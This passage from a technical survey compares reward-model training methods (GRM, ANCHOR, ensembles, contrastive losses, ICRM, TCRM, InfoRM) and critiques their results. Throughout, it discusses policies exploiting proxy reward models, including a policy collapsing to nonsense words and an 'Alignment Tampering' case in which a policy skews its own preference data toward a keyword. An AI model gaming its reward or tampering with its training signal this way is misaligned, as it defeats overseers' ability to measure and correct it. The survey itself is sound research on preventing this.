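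Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, developed a similar design for a different purpose. They put a reward head and a language head on one model with 551 million parameters, so that it could write several responses and choose the best. The language loss protects the language head, which remains in use. They also penalised the distance between the model's weights and their original values. They tested the model on language understanding and reasoning, and these tests do not show whether its rewards carry over to new preference data.

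### The adversarial argument for GRM

Yang and colleagues also derive the extra losses from a game between the reward model and a policy that tries to exploit it. The reward model minimises

L_reward + γ · max over π of [ average reward of π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss, π_ref is the starting policy and γ sets the weight of the adversary. The second term is large when a policy can find very high scores without moving far from π_ref.

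As in DPO, the reward r equals β ln(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π* is the adversary's best policy. Substituting this expression for r in a fraction α of the preference loss turns that fraction into the DPO loss. The same substitution turns the adversarial term into an SFT loss on the chosen responses, assuming their average reward is 0. Only the SFT loss comes from the adversarial term, and the researchers suggest this may be why it works better.

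In the derivation, the reward fully determines π*, so the text losses limit the reward directly. In practice, GRM replaces π* with the language head, which has its own output weights and shares only hidden states with the reward head. The language head can therefore reach a low loss while the reward head still gives some responses unreasonably high scores. GRM also uses only one of the two text losses at a time, although the derivation produces both, and nothing in its training makes the chosen responses' scores average 0.

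Two of the researchers' own experiments suggest that GRM works mainly by preserving features. In one, they removed the language head and added a term that raised the rewards of chosen responses. This version is closer to the derivation in that it uses only the reward model. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 70.0% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 70.3% for an ordinary reward model. The experiment is an imperfect test of the theory because the researchers omitted a normalising term that was too hard to compute.

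The other experiment used general pretraining text, such as web pages and books, for the text loss instead of the chosen responses. The derivation gives no reason for this to help, but with 400,000 pairs the result was about as good as standard GRM. With 40,000 pairs, general text gave a 4.2-point gain on HHH-Alignment, half of GRM's 8.4-point gain. Training the model to generate any text seems to protect the hidden states, and training on the chosen responses seems to help more than general text when preference data are scarce.

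### GRM's accuracy on fixed tests

The table compares GRM with an ordinary reward model and with the average score of three ordinary models trained from different random seeds. All use Gemma 2B and are trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback. The figures are pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
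| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Three models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Three models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 400,000 training pairs, GRM gained 1.1 points on familiar data and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment, the pattern one would expect from a method that protects general features. With 40,000 pairs, it beat, on both out-of-distribution tests, an ordinary model trained on 400,000.

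The size of the benefit is less certain. HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons, so 6.4 points is about 14 of them. On MT-Bench the gain was 2.2 points, and the three-model average did slightly better than GRM. Even a simple change to the preference loss, which requires a wider reward gap for pairs with very different ratings, reached 75.0% on HHH-Alignment and 72.6% on MT-Bench.

On RewardBench, GRM's lead over the three-model average varied with the backbone. With 400,000 pairs and Gemma 2B, GRM scored 71.5%, the three-model average 71.0% and an ordinary model 68.2%. With Mistral 7B, the corresponding scores were 79.5%, 76.6% and 76.3%. Both GRM scores come from a version with a linear reward head, which did better on this benchmark than the default two-layer head.

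Reducing the training set to 40,000 pairs lowered the ordinary Mistral model's RewardBench score by 8.1 points and GRM's by only 1.2. More than half of GRM's resulting lead came from the reasoning questions, where it scored 82.5% and the ordinary model 57.9%. But a model trained with label smoothing, which only discourages overconfident predictions, scored 79.7% on the same questions. The reasoning scores are also erratic. For example, GRM with Gemma 2B scored 77.0% when trained on 40,000 pairs and 69.3% when trained on 400,000. The reasoning scores are therefore weak evidence that GRM preserves the features needed for reasoning.

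The method also worked when Yang and colleagues updated all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using a much larger dataset. The resulting reward model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an existing one trained from the same base model on the same data.

### GRM under optimisation

The researchers next tested whether GRM resists overoptimisation. They trained proxy reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then used the proxies for best-of-n sampling with up to 405 samples. Among proxies based on Mistral 7B, GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. The gold scores of some other methods levelled off or fell beyond a KL divergence of 4, while GRM's kept rising.

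The differences were larger with PPO. Gold and proxy scores both rose when GRM was the reward model, but with the other reward models, gold scores began to fall early in training as proxy scores rose. GPT-4o also judged the GRM-trained policy against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model on 100 prompts. The GRM-trained policy won 68% of the comparisons with the Gemma-based reward models and 73% with the Mistral-based ones. It lost 27% and 21%, and the rest were ties.

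These PPO runs had no KL penalty, so only the reward model constrained the policy. This makes them a demanding test of the reward model, but developers who use a KL penalty should expect a smaller difference.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the labels on 25% of the training pairs, to imitate the 20% to 30% of labels that earlier work considers unreliable. Overoptimisation got worse for most methods, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. Random swaps are easier to handle than many human errors, because annotators who consistently favour long or confident answers repeat the same mistake, and a reward model can learn it.

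### Independent tests of GRM

The best-of-n and PPO experiments used prompts from Unified-Feedback, the same source as the reward models' training pairs. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GRM on prompts from a different source than its training pairs. They trained reward models on 80,000 Skywork pairs and optimised policies on Unified-Feedback prompts, with Gemma 2B as the backbone and the same gold model as Yang and colleagues.

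GRM's gold score still rose under PPO, but under best-of-n it fell as the number of samples grew. In best-of-n, GRM also did worse than an ordinary reward model, the kind of model it was meant to improve on. A combination of two separately trained reward models came between them. This test was closer to GRM's stated purpose than the original one.

Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, SMORM, which also puts a second head on the shared hidden states but trains it to predict ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. SMORM did best under both PPO and best-of-n, even when only the main reward head supplied the score, so the ratings apparently improved the hidden states. The comparison with GRM is uneven because SMORM was trained on human ratings that GRM did not have. Still, a second task that adds information about quality to the backbone may help more than one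 that only preserves pretrained features.

In another independent test, part of the GRAM experiments, Wang and colleagues added GRM's text loss to scalar reward models trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the text loss.

| Backbone | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3 → 72.7 | 74.1 → 77.4 | 76.0 → 79.7 |
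| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.3 → 65.6 | 72.8 → 71.2 | 76.1 → 72.4 |

The larger model reproduced the benefit, but the smaller one got worse on every test. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the original experiments succeeded with a 2-billion-parameter backbone.

A poor choice of α is one possible explanation. Yang and colleagues call α GRM's most influential setting and found that α = 0.1 was too high. They also tried a standard SFT loss, which is the negative log-probability of the chosen response. GRM's default is −log σ(β log π), where π is that probability and β is 0.1. For a response of ordinary length, this is close to a tenth of the standard loss, so the standard loss needs a smaller α. With 40,000 pairs, the standard loss gave 80.7% on HHH-Alignment at α = 0.001 but 72.4% at α = 0.005. Zhang and colleagues also report that GRM is sensitive to α and can be unstable in training.

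GRM therefore improves accuracy in some settings, but the improvement is unreliable without tuning. Protecting pretrained features may also have a drawback, since Christian and colleagues found that two GRMs retained a striking difference in values between their base models.

### ANCHOR: keeping hidden states near their starting point

GRM lets hidden states move as long as they remain useful for generating text. ANCHOR, which Le and colleagues developed for the weak-to-strong setting, penalises the movement itself. During training, a frozen copy of the pretrained model reads the same text as the reward model, and the loss is

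loss = preference loss + λ · (D_a + D_b)

For each response, a and b, D is the mean squared difference between the two models' final-layer hidden states, taken over the response's tokens and the entries of each hidden state. The preference loss uses the weak teacher's probabilities as targets. The developer discards the frozen copy after training, so scoring takes no extra compute. In one run, training took about 14% longer.

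The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained students on each dataset and tested them on all three datasets in the same category. The students were Llama or Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. Llama students had a Llama teacher with 1 billion parameters, and Qwen3 students had a Qwen3 teacher with 1.7 billion. The researchers compared ANCHOR with plain training on the teacher's labels, a version that rewards confident predictions, and SEAM, which uses the strong model's written reasons.

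ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. This count overstates its success on unfamiliar data, because it counts AOG and NTS separately for every transfer between datasets, though the two were always equal for ANCHOR. By accuracy on the target dataset alone, ANCHOR came first in 11 of 24 transfers, SEAM in 7, plain training in 4 and the confidence method in 2.

On average, ANCHOR beat plain training by 0.9 points on unfamiliar datasets and by 1.1 points on familiar ones. If it worked mainly by protecting features needed for unfamiliar data, its gain would probably be larger there, as GRM's was. The penalty may also keep the student from fitting errors in the teacher's labels, which would help on both kinds of dataset.

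### Comparing ANCHOR with other restraints

Any method that limits how much fine-tuning changes a model might preserve useful features, so Le and colleagues compared ANCHOR with several simpler methods. L2-SP penalises the squared distance of the weights from their pretrained values, much like the penalty that Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović used. Another method reduced the rank of the LoRA corrections from 16 to 8, and a third, weight interpolation, scaled the LoRA corrections to 75% of their size after training. The table shows how many points each Llama student scored above its teacher after training on HelpSteer3.

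| Method | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Confidence method | −2.12 | 8.06 | 7.64 |
| Rank-8 LoRA | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Weight interpolation | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every restraint beat plain training on both unfamiliar datasets, which supports the idea of limiting how far training moves the model. ANCHOR had the best overall balance, although L2-SP beat it on UltraFeedback. The confidence method transferred almost as well as ANCHOR without restraining the model, but it lost accuracy on the source dataset.

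Some of the simpler restraints also failed in other settings. With Qwen students trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping and rank-8 LoRA both did worse than plain training on all three datasets. Weight interpolation was fragile too, since halving the Llama student's corrections left it 17.2 points below its teacher on the source dataset.

The researchers then varied λ, the weight on ANCHOR's penalty. Accuracy on all three datasets rose as they lowered it from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ and then to 10⁻⁴, the smallest value they tried. Plain training, which has no penalty, was worse. The best value is therefore probably below 10⁻³, and it might be below 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁴, shifting every entry of the hidden states by 1 for both responses adds only 0.0002 to the loss, while giving each response in a clearly labelled pair a 50% chance of being preferred produces a loss of 0.69.

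The researchers also tested the hidden states directly by freezing the trained Llama students and fitting a new linear head to each one, using HelpSteer3's true labels. The new head correctly ranked 75.2% of HelpSteer3 pairs and 60.0% of Anthropic Helpful pairs after ANCHOR training, compared with 71.1% and 55.1% after plain training. On UltraFeedback the difference was under 1 point. ANCHOR's hidden states therefore make preferences easier for a linear head to predict. The comparison does not include the original pretrained model, so it can't show whether ANCHOR preserved this information or helped the model learn it.

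ANCHOR also improved response selection in a small best-of-4 test. On UltraFeedback prompts, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the top response 48.9% of the time with ANCHOR, compared with 45.2% with plain training.

### Where anchoring fails

With a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR scored 56.8%, while the teacher and a student with plain training both scored 59.4%. Changing λ or the anchored layer did not fix this. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored only 58.4% when trained on HelpSteer3's true labels, so the teacher's labels were not the main cause.

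The two datasets may reward different things, but that can't be the full explanation, because SEAM reached 67.6% on the same transfer with the same student model, although it scored 11.6 points below the teacher on HelpSteer3. SEAM uses the pretrained model's judgements when it creates the labels. The backbone evidently had knowledge useful for Anthropic Helpful, but keeping its hidden states near their starting point did not make the score reflect that knowledge.

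The averages show a similar limit. Le and colleagues compared each student with a model of the same size trained on the target dataset's true labels. On unfamiliar datasets, ANCHOR fell short of that model by 5.45 points, while an ordinary model trained on the source dataset's true labels fell short by 5.22. ANCHOR thus removed most of the harm from weak labels but left nearly all of the gap that comes from training on a different dataset.

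All of the anchored models learned from a weak teacher, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary reward models trained on human preferences. Researchers would need to apply the penalty to models trained on true labels to find out how much preserved features can help.

### Ensembles and weight averaging

An ensemble instead leaves each reward model's features alone and combines the scores of several models, in the hope that their errors differ. Suppose three models score a response 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0. The average is 0.93 and the minimum is −1.0. Using the minimum is more cautious, because a response then gets a good combined score only if every model scores it well.

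Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of three ordinary reward models. Averaging the models' scores ranked fixed pairs better than taking the minimum, and it beat a single model in every row of the earlier table that includes averaging. With 400,000 pairs, it came close to GRM, though it takes about three times as much computation to train and use. The minimum sometimes worked better for best-of-n and PPO, but it did not always prevent exploitation. In one published PPO example, the policy trained with the minimum answered a question about flying a kite by repeating a few nonsense words, while the policy trained with the average gave sensible advice.

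The three models had the same backbone and training pairs and differed only in their random seeds, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. An ensemble with different backbones might do better, but these experiments did not include one.

Weight averaging combines an ensemble into a single reward model by averaging the models' weights, so it takes less compute to run. Ramé and colleagues proposed this for reward models in 2024 under the name WARM. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested it on a difficult case in which the policy itself had skewed the preference data.

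One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter policy trained to write two kinds of response about equally often when a prompt contained "can you". The better responses mentioned "AI", and the worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the chosen response contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. A standard reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the word. When two responses had similar content, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time.

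Optimising against that reward model raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 19% to 100% under PPO, and from 20% to 60% under best-of-16. Replacing it with a weight-averaged model did not stop the increase under either method. Averaging can only cancel errors that differ between models, and here every model learned from labels with the same flaw. The researchers constructed this extreme case, so it is weak evidence about how well weight averaging works under ordinary changes of prompt or domain.

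Hahm and colleagues did not test GRM or ANCHOR, but there is no obvious reason why preserving features would solve this problem. A perfectly preserved representation can encode both the quality of a response and the presence of the word "AI", and these labels do little to train the reward head to use quality and ignore the word.

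## Do contrastive and step-by-step training signals give better representations?

GRM and ANCHOR are designed to preserve what the backbone has already learned. Other methods are meant to get more training signal from each preference pair. A response may have several hundred tokens, but the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the score at the last one. An extra loss can compare hidden states from different parts of the responses, or train the scores at earlier tokens, without new labels.

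### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to the two inputs in a positive pair and dissimilar representations to the two in a negative pair. With images, a positive pair is often two crops of one photograph, and a negative pair is two different photographs. The choice of pairs determines what the network learns to encode and what it learns to ignore.

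*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) was an early example of contrastive learning in reward modelling, using it to help reward models distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. Later that year, *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) applied contrastive learning to individual tokens.

For each preference pair, their method picks two random tokens from the chosen response. The hidden states at the earlier and the later token form a positive pair. The method then picks another token from the chosen response and one from the rejected response, and their hidden states form a negative pair. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two hidden states, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With c₊ for the positive pair's cosine and c₋ for the negative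 pair's, the loss is

contrastive loss = −log σ(c₊) − log(1 − σ(c₋))

Nath and colleagues print this formula without the minus signs, but minimising that version would push positive pairs apart, the opposite of what they describe.

If the cosines are 0.8 and 0.1, the two terms are 0.37 and 0.74, and the loss is about 1.12. Moving the cosines to 0.9 and −0.5 would lower it to 0.82. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.63 when the cosines are 1 and −1. Training adds half of this loss to the Bradley–Terry loss.

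A backbone can get a low contrastive loss by pointing all hidden states from chosen responses in one direction and all those from rejected responses in the other. A linear reward head could then distinguish good responses from bad ones well before the end of the response. However, some negative pairs are impossible to separate, because a hidden state depends only on the text so far. If both responses open with the same words, their hidden states are identical until the first difference.

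### The claimed link to a Q-function

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward expected from taking a given action in a given state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Nath and colleagues argue that their loss makes hidden states approximate a Q-function. The similarity between a token's hidden state and a "goal state" would then show how likely the response is to end well.

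The argument relies on a result that Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, proved for agents that learn to reach goals. Their positive pairs match a state and action with a state that the agent visited later, and their negative pairs match them with a random state. The agent's reward is the chance of being at the goal on the next step, so Q is the probability of being there in future, with later visits counting for less. The best possible similarity function f then satisfies

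e^f = Q / p(goal)

where p(goal) is how common the goal state is in the data overall. If an agent is in a certain doorway 10% of the time, and turning left raises that to 40%, then f for turning left is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The reward model's loss departs from these assumptions. The proof needs an f that can take any value, but a cosine can't exceed 1, so e^f can't exceed e (about 2.7), which puts the doorway example out of range. The negative pairs come from rejected responses to the same prompt rather than from random states, so the similarity mostly reflects how much more typical a state is of chosen responses than of rejected ones. Q also describes the policy that produced the data, which here is a different language model from the one later trained with the reward model.

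An experiment by Nath and colleagues suggests that the method works because it contrasts right and wrong solutions to the same problem, not because of its link to Q-functions. In one variant, they drew goal states at random, including from solutions to other problems, which is closer to the random states in the proof. Average AUROC on five unfamiliar maths sets fell from the main version's 0.83 to 0.77, below the 0.80 of an ordinary reward model.

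### Results on maths and chat

Nath and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built about 258,000 pairs of solutions to training problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The language model Mixtral wrote the solutions, which use Python code, and only the chosen solution in each pair reaches the right answer.

The two reward models started from the same 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, and one was trained with the ordinary loss and the other with the contrastive loss added. The table gives each reward model's AUROC on CodeLlama's solutions to test problems, and the percentage of problems CodeLlama solved before PPO and after PPO with each reward model.

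| Test set | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, contrastive | Solved before PPO | After PPO, ordinary | After PPO, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 75.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 60.1 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
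| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

AUROC rose by about 0.05 on GSM8K, about 0.09 on MATH, and an average of 0.04 on the other five sets, which Nath and colleagues count as out-of-distribution.

Those five sets are a weak test of generalisation. All are maths word problems, and GSM-Hard reuses GSM8K questions with larger numbers. The test solutions also resemble the training solutions, because the CodeLlama model was trained on Mixtral's solutions from the same dataset. The ordinary reward model did better on all five sets than on MATH, so the supposedly unfamiliar problems were easier to judge than some familiar ones. The contrastive loss also helped less on the five sets than on familiar data, whereas GRM's gains were larger on unfamiliar data.

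*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer maths model. The contrastive loss gave slightly lower pairwise accuracy on the same five sets (82.2% against 83.0%), but the resulting policy solved more problems (88.5% against 83.1%).

When choosing among 50 solutions to each MATH problem, the contrastive model picked a correct one 51.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the ordinary model. Taking the most common of the 50 answers, with no reward model, gave 55.6%. The contrastive model beat this only when combined with voting. A vote among its five highest-scoring solutions gave 59.7%, while the same method with the ordinary model gave 54.0%.

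Nath and colleagues also used the hidden states directly, averaging the final hidden states of all the chosen training solutions to get a single goal state. They then discarded any solution whose hidden state had a negative cosine similarity with the goal state at any token. A vote among the remaining solutions gave 59.6%. Stopping each solution at its first negative cosine would have saved about 56% of the tokens.

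This cosine gives a developer little information beyond the reward score, since the two had a correlation of at least 0.98 on partial GSM8K solutions. An unfinished solution can therefore score highly if it looks promising, which a policy might exploit. The researchers looked for such exploitation in a run with five passes through the PPO prompts and found no sign of it.

PPO produced smaller gains than the AUROC results might suggest. The policy trained with the contrastive model was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with the ordinary model, on average across the seven sets, weighted by size. But it exceeded its starting accuracy on every set, while the other policy got worse on four. Nath and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because the reward models were trained on Mixtral's solutions rather than the policy's own.

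On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the contrastive loss raised pairwise accuracy from 68.2% to 70.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone. The test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so this result does not measure accuracy under distribution shift. The ordinary model may also have been a weak baseline. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, an ordinary reward model built on the next version of Llama scored 72.2% on held-out pairs from this data. The two setups differ, and such differences evidently affect accuracy as much as the contrastive loss does.

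### Scores partway through a response

A reward head can compute a score at any token, but the ordinary loss does not train it to predict from earlier tokens how the response will turn out, which is what a value model does.

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Alex Nikulkov of Meta tested what reward models' scores contain before the end of a response. He trained ordinary reward models on seven backbones with up to 32 billion parameters. They ranked 84% to 94% of held-out pairs correctly using scores from the end of the response, but only 48% to 60% using scores from the midpoint, often no better than guessing. The first halves did contain useful information, because a model trained with his method ranked 88.9% of pairs correctly from them.

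This is a problem for reinforcement learning methods that take token-by-token rewards from a model trained only on whole responses. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) lists four such methods. One, R3HF, assumes that an ordinary reward model can already judge partial responses. The midpoint results suggest that this assumption is often false, although scores near the end of a response are more reliable.

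### Intra-trajectory consistency

One way to train a reward model's scores at earlier tokens in a response is to require neighbouring scores to be similar. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, argue that the scores should be most similar where the next token is predictable, because it then adds little information.

Suppose a score is the probability that a response will turn out well. The score before a token is then the average of the scores after each possible next token, weighted by how likely each token is. If the next token has a probability of 0.95 and leads to a score of 0.7, while the alternatives average 0.3, the score before it is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68. If the token's probability is only 0.2, the score before it is 0.38, so a large jump to 0.7 is reasonable.

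Their method, ICRM, gets the probabilities from a separate language model. It turns the score at each token into a number s between 0 and 1, by subtracting the other response's average score and applying σ. For two neighbouring tokens of a chosen response, the added loss is

loss = −p · ( s₂ log s₁ + s₁ log s₂ )

where p is the probability of the second token. Training treats p and the multipliers in front of the logarithms as constants. For a rejected response, 1 − s takes the place of s.

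With p = 0.9, s₁ = 0.6 and s₂ = 0.8, the terms are 0.37 and 0.12. Both scores move up, but the push on the lower one is more than twice as strong, so the gap between them shrinks. With p = 0.1, the push is nine times weaker.

The loss gives every part of a response the label of the whole response, which is often wrong for that part. If a solution has nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth, all ten steps get a low target. These errors should partly cancel over many examples, because sound steps also occur in chosen responses, but the signal is much cruder than labels for individual steps.

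Zhou and colleagues added ICRM to GRM, weighting it at 10% and the usual preference loss at 90%. With a Gemma 2B backbone, the RewardBench average rose from 73.0% to 75.8% with 40,000 training pairs, and from 73.2% to 75.7% with 400,000. In the smaller run, most of the gain came from the harder chat questions, where accuracy rose from 41.0% to 48.2%, still below chance. Yang and colleagues had reported 69.5% for GRM with 40,000 pairs, 3.5 points below Zhou and colleagues' reproduction, so reimplementing GRM changed the result by more than adding ICRM did.

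With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone and more training data, accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 86.8%. The difference was larger when Zhou and colleagues combined the scores at the last several tokens. When each token had half the weight of the one after it, ICRM scored 89.1% and GRM 86.8%. When each had 90% of the weight of the one after it, ICRM still scored 86.9%, but GRM dropped to 76.0%. This is good evidence that ICRM makes the scores before the last token more meaningful.

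The evidence for the theory about predictable tokens is weaker. In the 40,000-pair experiment, removing the token probabilities from the loss lowered accuracy only from 75.8% to 75.2%. Removing the weights based on neighbouring scores lowered it to 73.5%, barely above GRM. Simply penalising the difference between neighbouring scores gave 73.3%.

ICRM brought small improvements in practice. A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model chose from 2 to 16 solutions that a Llama 3 model wrote for each of 500 MATH problems, and average accuracy was 48.6% with ICRM and 46.7% with GRM. Going from 8 to 16 solutions lowered accuracy by 4.2 points with GRM and 1.2 with ICRM, so ICRM may resist mild overoptimisation better. A chat policy trained on ICRM's choices beat one trained on GRM's in 50.6% of comparisons and lost in 47.3%, a difference too small to be conclusive with about 500 prompts.

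### Temporally coherent reward modelling

Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), gives the earlier scores a more precise meaning. The score at each token should equal the average final score of responses that begin the same way. TCRM adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss, each summed over the tokens of a response:

lookahead penalty = (score at this token − final score)²

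smoothness penalty = (score at this token − score at the next token)²

Minimizing squared error makes the model predict an average. If half the responses with a certain opening end with a score of 3 and half with −1, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is 1. The smoothness penalty leads to the same result one step at a time, since each score becomes the average of the possible next scores. These are the two standard ways of training a value model in reinforcement learning, called Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning respectively.

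With both penalties, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as a fixed target. Nikulkov says this protects accuracy on full responses, but his published figures for the lookahead penalty suggest the opposite at six of the seven strengths he tried.

He trained the models on 90% of an 80,000-pair Skywork dataset and tested them on the rest. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for four of the seven backbones, first at the end of the response and then at the midpoint. It includes implicit reward models, which produce a running score automatically.

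| Backbone | Ordinary | Implicit | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 79.8 / 75.3 | 86.5 / 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 84.7 |

TCRM made scores at the midpoint of a response far more accurate, especially with large backbones. Accuracy on full responses barely changed, with differences of −0.6 to +0.4 points across all seven backbones. Implicit models did well at the midpoint but were much less accurate on full responses.

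Stronger penalties can reduce accuracy. With the lookahead penalty alone, a weight of 0.01 raised the Llama model's midpoint accuracy from 53.4% to 77.9% without lowering its final accuracy, but a weight of 1 lowered its final accuracy from 92.6% to 72.8%.

In one example, the earlier scores showed where a response went wrong. The prompt asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response listed 10 where 8 should have been. TCRM's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as later numbers came out right, while the ordinary model's score jumped around throughout. Over many responses, TCRM's scores for partial responses only roughly matched the expected final score. They tended to be too conservative: when a partial response scored highly, the full response usually scored even higher.

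Nikulkov also trained on each of three preference datasets and tested on the other two. Averaged over the six transfers, TCRM was 0.7 points more accurate than the ordinary loss on full responses. Nearly all of that gain came from the transfer from Skywork to UltraFeedback, where accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.4%. Accuracy fell in two of the other transfers.

The results on RewardBench 2 are also mixed. TCRM raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 47.4 to 53.2, but the stronger reward models changed by only about a point, and the 14-billion-parameter one got worse. None of these tests examines the hidden states separately from the reward head. Fitting a new head to the frozen backbone, as Le and colleagues did for ANCHOR, would show whether TCRM improves the representation or only how the head uses it.

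The earlier scores are also less useful in unfamiliar domains. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, and its F1 score balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones. A TCRM model trained on maths solutions, with labels only for the final answer, scored 44.9, slightly ahead of the best implicit model at 43.2, but the same method trained on the Skywork pairs scored 23.7. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels for each step scored 73.5, so TCRM is a poor substitute for step labels when they are available.

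TCRM's clearest practical benefit is that it reduces the memory and time needed for PPO training. PPO normally trains a value model separate from the reward model, but a single TCRM model can serve as both. In Nikulkov's tests with 8-billion-parameter models, using one frozen TCRM model for both roles reduced peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. A variant that trained a small LoRA adapter for the value predictions saved as much memory but no time. Its policy was about as good as one from ordinary PPO. Gemini 3 Pro rated the TCRM policy's answers better on 33.7% of 1,000 prompts and the ordinary policy's better on 34.3%, and the rest were ties or depended on the order of the answers.

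## Can a reward model be trained to ignore irrelevant features?

Methods that preserve pretrained features, such as GRM and ANCHOR, leave both useful and spurious features available to the reward head. Some researchers try to remove the spurious features, which requires a way to distinguish them from useful ones.

### Several scoring rules can fit the same labels

Suppose the chosen response in every training pair is both more accurate and longer than the rejected one. Let a be 1 for an accurate response and 0 for an inaccurate one, and let l be 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. Each rule in the table scores the chosen response 2 points higher, so all three have the same Bradley–Terry loss of 0.13. The rules give different results for a new pair with a short accurate response and a long inaccurate one.

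| Scoring rule | Lead of the chosen response in training | Lead of the short accurate answer | Implied probability that people prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| a + l | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 2l | 2 | −2 | 12% |

Real datasets include pairs in which the shorter response won, and with enough of them the rule based on accuracy would have a lower loss than the rule based on length. This may be why the WorldPM models relied less on length as their training data grew. But more data does not help if the annotators prefer longer answers, because a rule that gives some weight to length then fits their labels best. The same problem arises with flattery when annotators like replies that agree with the user.

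### InfoRM: limiting what reaches the reward head

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a noisy channel between the backbone and the score. A linear layer turns the hidden state into a mean μ and a spread σ for each of up to 128 latent dimensions. The model then draws a latent vector s = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and a small network computes the score from s. This is a Gaussian information bottleneck, and training aims to maximise

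I(S;Y) − β · I(X;S|Y)

Here X is the text, S the latent vector, Y the preference label and β a positive weight. I(S;Y) is the mutual information between the latent vector and the label, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label on average. I(X;S|Y) is the information the latent vector gives about the text once the label is known. The objective therefore favours latent vectors that predict the label and discourages them from storing other information about the text.

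Neither quantity is practical to compute for text, so the researchers use bounds. They begin by replacing I(X;S|Y) with the larger I(X;S), which also counts information about the label. This changes very little. The latent vector depends on the label only through the text, so I(X;S|Y) = I(X;S) − I(S;Y), and the replacement has the same effect as raising β from, say, 0.091 to 0.1. Bounding the remaining terms gives a loss they can minimise:

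loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + β · (KL_c + KL_r)

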